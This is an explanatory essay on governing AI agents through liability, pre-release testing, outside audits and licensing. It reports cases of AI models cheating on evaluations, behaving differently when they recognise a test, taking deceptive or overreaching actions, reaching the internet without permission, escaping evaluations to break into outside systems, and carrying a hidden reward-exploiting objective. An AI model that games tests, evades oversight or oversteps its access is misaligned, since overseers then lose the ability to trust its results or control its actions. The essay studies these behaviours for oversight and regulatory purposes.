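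Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that lawsuits can discourage useful innovation, a criticism that supporters of liability often make of regulation. Courts make mistakes, and a firm that cannot predict those mistakes may decide not to develop a useful product. In their model, a regulator can encourage such firms by setting safety standards in advance and letting compliance reduce or sometimes remove their liability. This works only if the regulator has learned something useful about which firms are dangerous.

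These arguments for liability don't change the fact that a developer can't pay more than it owns. They are persuasive for the accounting firm and for most of what AI agents do in offices, but much less so for the chemical plants. Still, the developer's limited assets don't justify abolishing lawsuits over the plants. Even with the $30 million system the regulator orders, the agents cause $50 million of expected harm a year, and without liability the developer would pay for none of it.

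## What testing before release can establish

In the chemical plant example, everyone knew that the monitoring system would halve the yearly chance of a gas leak. In practice, someone would have to find that out, and the main way to do so before release is to test the agents. Auditors, licensing authorities and the writers of safety cases all use these tests.

### Ability, inclination and safeguards

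A capability test measures what an agent can do when it tries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asks them to break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden string of characters. A propensity test measures what an agent tends to do when it has a choice. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at AISI gave four models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. A safeguard test measures whether filters, monitors and human checks would stop an agent that attempted something harmful.

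METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) similarly sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that these agents plausibly had all three needed for a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make one highly robust.

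For the purchasing agent, a capability test would show that it can read stock records and cancel orders, which is what the company bought it to do. A propensity test might show how often it cancels an order it should have questioned. A safeguard test might show whether the buyer who has to confirm the cancellation notices the mistake. A good result on one of these tests can't make up for not running another.

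Low scores on a capability test are also hard to interpret, because the agent may lack the ability, may have been given poor instructions, or may have held back. Propensity tests depend on how realistic the scenario is. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said it had put little weight on propensity benchmarks. It learned more from agents' behavior on hard tasks, where they routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or appear to finish it.

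### What a clean run proves

Suppose the purchasing company tries its agent on *n* tasks and nothing goes wrong. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that would produce a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

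Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If an agent completes *n* trials without failing, testers can state with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were higher, the agent would get through all *n* trials without failing less than one time in twenty.

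Completing 3,000 test tasks without a failure puts an agent's failure rate below 1 in 1,000. That may be good enough for one small office, but an agent that carries out 10 million tasks a day for all its customers could still fail 10,000 times a day. The test cannot show whether it will fail that often or never.

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million tasks takes about 3 million trials without a failure. At 10 million tasks daily, even that rate would allow up to ten failures a day. Checking the results by hand, at two minutes each, would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Software can grade results much faster, but it also makes mistakes. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*. With one failure in 3,000 trials, that limit would allow nearly 16,000 failures a day.

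*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

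That is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. Road tests can therefore establish a car's injury rate long before its death rate.

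Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. But it accumulated those miles by putting driverless cars on the road, which is the decision the test miles were supposed to justify.

### Why the formula flatters AI agents

The rule of three assumes that each trial is independent, that the trials resemble real use, and that the system doesn't change after testing. Tests of cars on public roads come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but tests of AI agents often don't.

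If the 3,000 test tasks are 100 situations, each reworded 30 times, and the agent treats every rewording alike, the company has run only 100 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3 per cent, or up to 300,000 failures a day at 10 million tasks a day. Failures in use can be linked too, because an agent that misreads one hospital's stock records will probably misread those of every hospital that keeps them in the same way. A criminal who discovers a rare instruction that makes an agent misbehave will use it as often as he can.

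Tests can also leave out the conditions that cause failures. If the company had built its test from complete stock records, the agent could have passed every trial and still cut off the dialysis ward. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) that testers often choose prompts because they are likely to provoke failures. Choosing prompts this way helps testers find failures, but the results are a poor basis for estimating how common those failures will be.

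Tests can also make an agent look less safe than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests.

The agent may also change after testing. Engineers who certify an aircraft component can usually assume that the approved design is the one that will fly. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the owner of an AI application often cannot assume this, because the application may run on another company's model, which that company can update without notice. The company that buys the agent can also change it by rewriting its instructions or giving it access to a payment account. After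 any of these changes, the 3,000 clean tasks are evidence about an agent that is no longer in use.

### Models that recognise a test

A longer test does not solve these problems if the agent can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to identify which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model rates the test record as more likely to be a test about 89 per cent of the time.

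Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether models do so unprompted or act on it. The evidence on whether recognising a test changes models' behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they write that they are in a test, and Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap of more than 1 per cent in only 5 of 25 models. However, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which Abdelnabi and Salem changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being in a test.

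Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported giving two Anthropic models a task with a tempting but dishonest shortcut. When the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut fell from 57 to 53 per cent. For Claude Fable 5.2, it fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

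Fable 5.2's reaction to the line peralice added seems to conflict with a finding by Hsu and Arnesen, who saw no significant change when they told agents only that they were being tested. But results shifted strongly when they told agents what the test was for, and shifted the opposite way when they named the wrong purpose. Fable 5.2 may have reacted because peralice's line mentioned agent behaviour, which gave away part of the test's purpose.

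Anthropic looks for signs of test awareness inside its models as well as in what they write. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the records from an automated audit, such signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Without that, a regulator doesn't know whether to trust the audit less or in which direction to correct it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

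If an agent does behave differently in tests, 3 million clean trials will establish only how it behaves in tests.

### Models that cheat

Cheating affects capability tests most, because it can make a model look more able than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in mid-2026, defines cheating as any action that breaks a test's rules or goes outside its scope to reach the goal. Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests at least some of the time, without being prompted to. AISI used another AI model to read the full record of each attempt at a test, and compared its verdicts with examples that staff had identified by hand. This monitor misses some cases, so the counts of cheating are minimums.

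Asking the models about their cheating proved unreliable. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a good deal.

A model's cheating can leave testers without a usable measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. The result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it had caught the model cheating.

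| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

The lowest figure is roughly the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the highest would be nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress.

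METR also found the visible cheating partly reassuring. If OpenAI's monitoring catches a model cheating and hiding it, the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. A later model that misbehaved much less in tests could worry METR more, because training might have taught it to avoid detection rather than to behave well. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell which had happened.

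Some cheating depends on recognising the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, asked to search the web for obscure facts, worked out which published test it was taking and obtained the answers.

### What tests are still good for

A failure in a test is much easier to interpret than a success. If the purchasing agent cancels one dialysis order in a realistic trial, the company knows that this can happen and can require a buyer's confirmation before any hospital depends on the agent. The company can see that this precaution is worth $5,000 a year without knowing the exact failure rate.

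Tests can also compare versions of a model. Williams and colleagues developed a method that takes the opening of a real ChatGPT conversation, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and counts the misbehaviour. They studied four releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of misbehaviour later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The method had predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Because the openings were real, the models identified the conversations as tests about as rarely as they did in ordinary use.

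The method was worse at predicting exact rates. One type of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as forecast, at 35.2 per 100,000 replies instead of 1.7. Across all 20 types in the main study, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would not change. The researchers also expected to detect new misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003 per cent of cases, which would be 300 times a day for a system handling 10 million tasks a day. Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots, because their next step depends on how databases, websites and other tools respond.

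Comparisons between two versions can mislead when one is better at recognising tests. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut less often than Fable 5.1, by 23 percentage points without the added line and 46 with it, so a regulator could double the apparent improvement by adding that line.

Perhaps the most practical use of a test is deciding how much an agent may do. If the purchasing agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a mistake, a company could let it handle 100 orders a day. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it would make one mistake every ten days, and if a buyer catches nine in ten mistakes, one would go uncorrected every hundred days. If the agent then completes 30,000 orders without a mistake, the upper limit on its failure rate falls to 1 in 10,000, and the company could allow 1,000 orders a day at the same risk. Real orders also provide better evidence than invented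 ones. This approach works only where the first failure is tolerable, so it should not be used to learn how often an agent releases toxic gas.

### When the test does the harm

Testing a dangerous ability can itself cause harm, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In a separate incident, AISI set up a cybersecurity test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying, and used an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI acknowledges that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

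Developers have started to treat such behaviour as evidence about the models themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low". It had previously rated the risk "very low", but recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

A legislature that requires tests of dangerous abilities before release should also regulate the tests, for instance by requiring isolation and live monitoring. Arnold and Llerena want transparency laws to focus less on public release and more on unreleased models, because developers may run these with fewer safeguards than the models they sell.

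## Audits by outside parties

Developers run most safety tests on their own models and decide which results to publish. An outside auditor can check whether they ran those tests properly. The auditor can also examine what model tests don't cover, such as who was monitoring the agents and how staff responded to alerts.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose the hospitals had asked for an independent audit of the purchasing agent after a three-month trial. The auditor would need a standard to judge the agent against. Here the standard is the company's own policy, which requires a human buyer to approve every purchase over $5,000, but it could also be a law or an industry code.

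The company and the auditor agree on the scope of the audit. They might include the agent's instructions, the accounts it can use and every purchase it made during the trial, but leave out the hospitals' stock records, which the company doesn't own. In that case the auditor would not learn about the ward that keeps its stock in a separate system.

The auditor needs access to purchase logs, approval records and staff. If the agent made 2,000 purchases of more than $5,000 each, the auditor might pick 60 at random and ask to see the approval for each. If 5 per cent of the 2,000 purchases had no approval, the sample would contain at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. If only five had no approval, the chance would be about 14 per cent. Since computers record both the purchases and the approvals, the auditor could do better by comparing the two lists in full.

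A complete set of approvals does not prove that anyone read the orders. In an interview, a buyer might admit to approving the whole day's orders in one go, and the time stamps would confirm it.

The auditor then drafts the findings and gives the company a chance to correct factual errors, such as a missed approval that a buyer gave by email. The final report goes to the company's board and the hospitals, perhaps with the prices removed. The hospitals can extend the trial, insist on changes or end it. If they were going to continue the trial regardless of the findings, the company would have little reason to fix anything.

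### Keeping to a policy and being safe

The purchasing company could pass this audit with a perfect record, and its agent could still cut off supplies to the dialysis ward by cancelling an order, because the policy covers only purchases. To find out whether the agent was safe, the auditor would have to start with how patients could be injured and then work out what would prevent those injuries.

A frontier developer could have the same gap. OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents did not extend to the evaluations that its agents escaped from. If a company promised in its policy only to monitor coding agents, an auditor could confirm that the company had kept its promise and still miss the dangerous part of its work.

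An advantage of auditing against a policy is that two competent auditors will usually agree on whether the developer followed it. Whether a system is safe enough is a matter of judgement, and an auditor who runs safety tests faces the same statistical limits as the developer. But a developer that writes its own policy can make it easy to follow.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and also evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. An audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. The paper has dozens of contributors, including Ramakrishnan and Weil, who disagree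 about liability. Several others work for organisations that test or audit AI systems and could gain from the demand the proposal would create.

### What each kind of access allows

An auditor with access only to the public product can send it requests and study the replies. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can also run the model without its safety filters, look inside it for signs that it recognises a test, and train it further to see whether it has abilities it did not show. Auditors can use company records and interviews to answer questions about people, which they cannot settle by studying the model.

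| Access | What an auditor can check | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the released system answers the auditor's requests | Unreleased models and unpublished test results |
| Model internals | Hidden abilities, signs of test recognition, behaviour without filters | What staff knew and how the company uses the model |
| Records and staff | Whether the developer ran the tests it reported, kept to its policy and acted on alerts | Anything staff did not record or have concealed |

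An auditor with access only to the public product could have learned little in advance about the attack on Hugging Face, because one of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never released. An expert with access to that model's internals might have found its tendency to break out. Only someone who could read internal messages or talk to staff would have learned that in late May a team had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

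In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much an auditor's access matters. They trained a model to have a hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model requests and did not find it. Only one team had such limited access, so the comparison is suggestive at best, and the training data may have helped the other teams more than the internals did.

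Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's claims and look at the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors would have enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

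Giving auditors deeper access makes a leak more damaging. A developer might therefore let only a few auditors read its most sensitive documents, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could instead have an AI system summarise material the auditors are not allowed to see, but they would then have to trust the summary.

An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding, so that the finding lapses when those conditions no longer hold. They would also combine periodic audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

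### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York, although Capitol News Illinois reports that New York's version required a single audit when a developer first became large enough to qualify.

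The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the number of operations. Such a developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

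The auditor checks whether a developer complies with the Act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires each developer to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its unreleased models and manages their internal use. The Illinois General Assembly specified the topics but left most of the content to the developer, which can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The audit therefore mainly tests whether a company follows its own framework, though the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail.

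The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Harm from the purchasing agent falls far below that threshold, and the company that bought the agent would not need an audit anyway because it trains no models.

The developer chooses and pays the audit firm but cannot make the payment depend on the results. Neither the developer nor the firm may have a financial interest in the other. For the individuals who carry out the audit, the Act requires only that the report disclose any conflicts of interest, so an employee of the firm who still owned shares in the developer could apparently take part.

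Auditors must have access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require them to read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy the documents or take notes. The auditors must sign a report that states whether the developer substantially complied, explains any important deviations, recommends improvements, and describes the methods and information they used.

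Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, but the Act gives them no express right to see the rest. The Act exempts unredacted reports from freedom of information requests, which suggests that they may sometimes obtain one. Otherwise, the attorney general may have to go to court to find out whether a company used a trade secret claim to hide something embarrassing.

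Only the attorney general can sue a developer for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each violation after that. A thorough audit could cost more than $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The attention attracted by refusing an audit would probably hurt a company more than the fine. The Act does not create a right for victims to sue over a violation, but it does not change their existing rights.

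### The White House Accord and the draft federal bill

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks for four layers of control over frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists these as internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports. Assessing whether the controls work is more demanding than checking whether the company followed its policy.

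The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then agreed to do. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

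The Accord contains no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcement and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, criticises the Accord for leaving open who may act as an auditor, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could both keep their promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but she is right about the gap, because a company could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge them.

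Companies probably cannot use the Accord to avoid an Illinois audit. The Act lets a developer comply by following federal rules only if those rules require independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* would regulate auditors as well as developers. Licensed verification organisations would check developers' work. Licensing gives the government power over auditors, because an organisation that approves bad work can lose its right to operate. The government lacks this power under the Accord, and Illinois has not given itself this power either.

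Licensing auditors may not be enough if developers can pick the most lenient one. US regulators had formally recognised the main credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. But the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated securities later collapsed.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is an early test of whether companies will obey an audit law for AI. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

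The main measure is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects or rejects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and still comply. A rejected candidate might, however, use the figure in a discrimination claim.

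Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. An employer with a poor audit result also has an incentive to decide that its tool is not covered. The researchers used the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether an employer broke the law or was exempt.

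The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

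Illinois has avoided part of this problem. Its law covers developers based on computing power and revenue, which are easier to establish than whether software "substantially" assisted a manager, and the state will publish a list of the large developers that have registered. With perhaps a dozen companies to watch instead of thousands of employers, an attorney general could notice a missing audit without waiting for a complaint, but would find it harder to tell whether the audits are any good.

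### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on the quality of audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial.

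The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers revisited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so a lack of skill cannot explain the false readings.

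Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall that came mostly from the plants that had polluted most. More accurate reports thus led to lower pollution, even though the limits had not changed.

The trial changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked them all at the same time, so it cannot show which change mattered most. It also involved measurements that an engineer could repeat. An inspector could similarly recheck an AI auditor's test results, perhaps more cheaply, by running the same tests on a stored copy of the model. Judgements would be harder to check, such as whether a developer's board took a warning seriously, because a second auditor might honestly disagree with the first.

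No comparable trial exists for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues point out that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in unreleased models, and that developers then fixed those problems. This is good evidence that outsiders can find problems developers missed. It does not show how many problems the outsiders missed, or whether a firm that depended on the developer for its income would have reported the problems that were found.

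### When a certifier has to pay

An auditor who expects to pay damages for a careless report has another reason to be thorough. But victims may not be able to sue the auditor, as women with defective breast implants discovered.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. EU law required an approved private body to assess PIP's quality system, and PIP used the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never inspected the business records or had the implants examined. The French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010.

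Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received the implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown which silicone PIP was buying. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or read business records. But once it had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court accepted that certification existed to protect patients, but held that their right to compensation depended on national law.

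National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, but in 2020 it ruled in a health insurer's case that a certifier could be liable if it had breached duties meant to protect patients. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The EU has since changed its medical device rules to require certifiers to make unannounced visits as well.

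A court that applied the 2017 ruling to an AI auditor would look closely at what the auditor had seen. An auditor who read only a developer's policies and found them in order might owe victims nothing. One who saw logs of agents reaching the internet without permission, and did not ask about them, would be much more likely to be held liable. Auditors would therefore have an incentive to ask to see less. Rules that specify the minimum an auditor must examine would reduce that incentive. Illinois specifies this only in general terms.

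An auditor's liability also depends on the kind of harm. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as airworthy owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. But in *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords held that a surveyor who had allowed a ship to sail owed no such duty to the owners of cargo lost when it sank. If an auditor had carelessly approved the purchasing agent, the dialysis patient would have a reasonable claim in England. The supplier who relied on the false email would probably have none, like the lender in *Ultramares* who had relied on careless accountants.

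Even a successful claim against an auditor may recover little, because a firm with $20 million cannot compensate the victims of a $5 billion disaster. A firm facing that risk might demand an enormous fee or refuse the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors from some legal claims if they act in good faith and follow established practice. A legislature could also require auditors to carry insurance up to a fixed amount, so that careless auditors would still have something to lose.

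### Who should choose, pay and check the auditor

A simple calculation shows why the changes in Gujarat could work. Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem and expects future fees worth *V* from the developer. Reporting the problem raises the chance of losing those fees by *r*. If the auditor hides it, there is a chance *d* that someone will find out, which would cost the auditor *F*. Honesty pays financially when

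*d* × *F* > *r* × *V*

If an auditor's future fees from a developer are worth $10 million and reporting a problem raises the chance of losing them by 30 percentage points, reporting it costs the auditor $3 million on average. If an inspector rechecks one audit in five and would always discover concealment, the penalty for concealment must exceed $15 million to outweigh that loss. A small firm may be unable to pay that much. If a public body assigns auditors instead, the developer cannot dismiss them, so reporting a problem no longer raises the chance of losing fees, and even a small penalty is enough.

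Lawmakers could copy this by requiring every large developer to pay into a fund from which a public body hires auditors. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its Act, so it has a way to collect the money, but it lets each developer choose its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest less drastic measures that would help with part of the problem: standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms.

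They would also create a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The accounting board's record suggests that auditors need such inspections. In about 46 per cent of the company audits it reviewed in 2023, its inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors chose many of the audits because they were riskier, so the rate across all audits was probably lower.

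Many of these measures worsen a second problem, the shortage of people who can audit a frontier developer. Ramakrishnan observed that many of the people qualified to do so used to work for one, and that some still own its shares. A two-year waiting period after leaving a developer would exclude people with a conflict of interest, but also those who best understand how a developer's monitoring works and where staff might cut corners. Requiring former employees to sell their shares and barring them from auditing their former employer would lose less expertise.

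MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, which will help to some extent. Not every auditor needs all of that expertise. Accountants know how to test whether a company's controls work and its records are complete, and they could work alongside specialists who can examine a model. Desai describes a service from an accountants' association and an AI assurance company that pairs a conventional examination of a firm's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

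Since only a few developers are large enough to need an audit under the Illinois Act, a small number of auditors could cover them. But if only three firms were qualified, random assignment would send the same auditor back to a developer about one year in three. Each firm would also know that it might soon want work from the company it was criticising. Both problems would make independent rechecks more important, and the public body would need a few experts of its own to do them.

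## Licences and approval before release

An auditor can report that an AI agent is dangerous, but the company may keep using it unless a customer or a court intervenes. If the company needs a licence, it cannot use the agent until an authority is satisfied.

### The parts of a licence

Suppose a legislature required a licence for AI agents that handle medical supplies. It would have to define the trigger, the event that makes a licence necessary. If the trigger were placing an order, a company would not need a licence for an agent that only cancels orders, even though a cancellation injured the dialysis patient.

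The law must also specify who applies for approval. The purchasing company knows the hospitals and their stock records, while the developer knows the model and holds its test results. The developer could get the model approved once, and each company that used it could then apply for approval to use it in its own setting. Otherwise the purchasing company would depend on the developer's goodwill for evidence about the model.

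The applicant has to meet a standard, such as no wrongful cancellation of a critical item in 3,000 trials on these hospitals' records. The law might let the applicant run the trials, or it might assign them to an outside laboratory or the authority's staff.

A decision deadline protects applicants from endless delay, but the law has to specify what happens if the authority misses it. An overloaded authority will let agents through unexamined if a missed deadline counts as approval, and officials can block a product by doing nothing if it counts as refusal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework on this point. Under that framework, the government would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block one, and the developer could release the model if the evaluation ran late.

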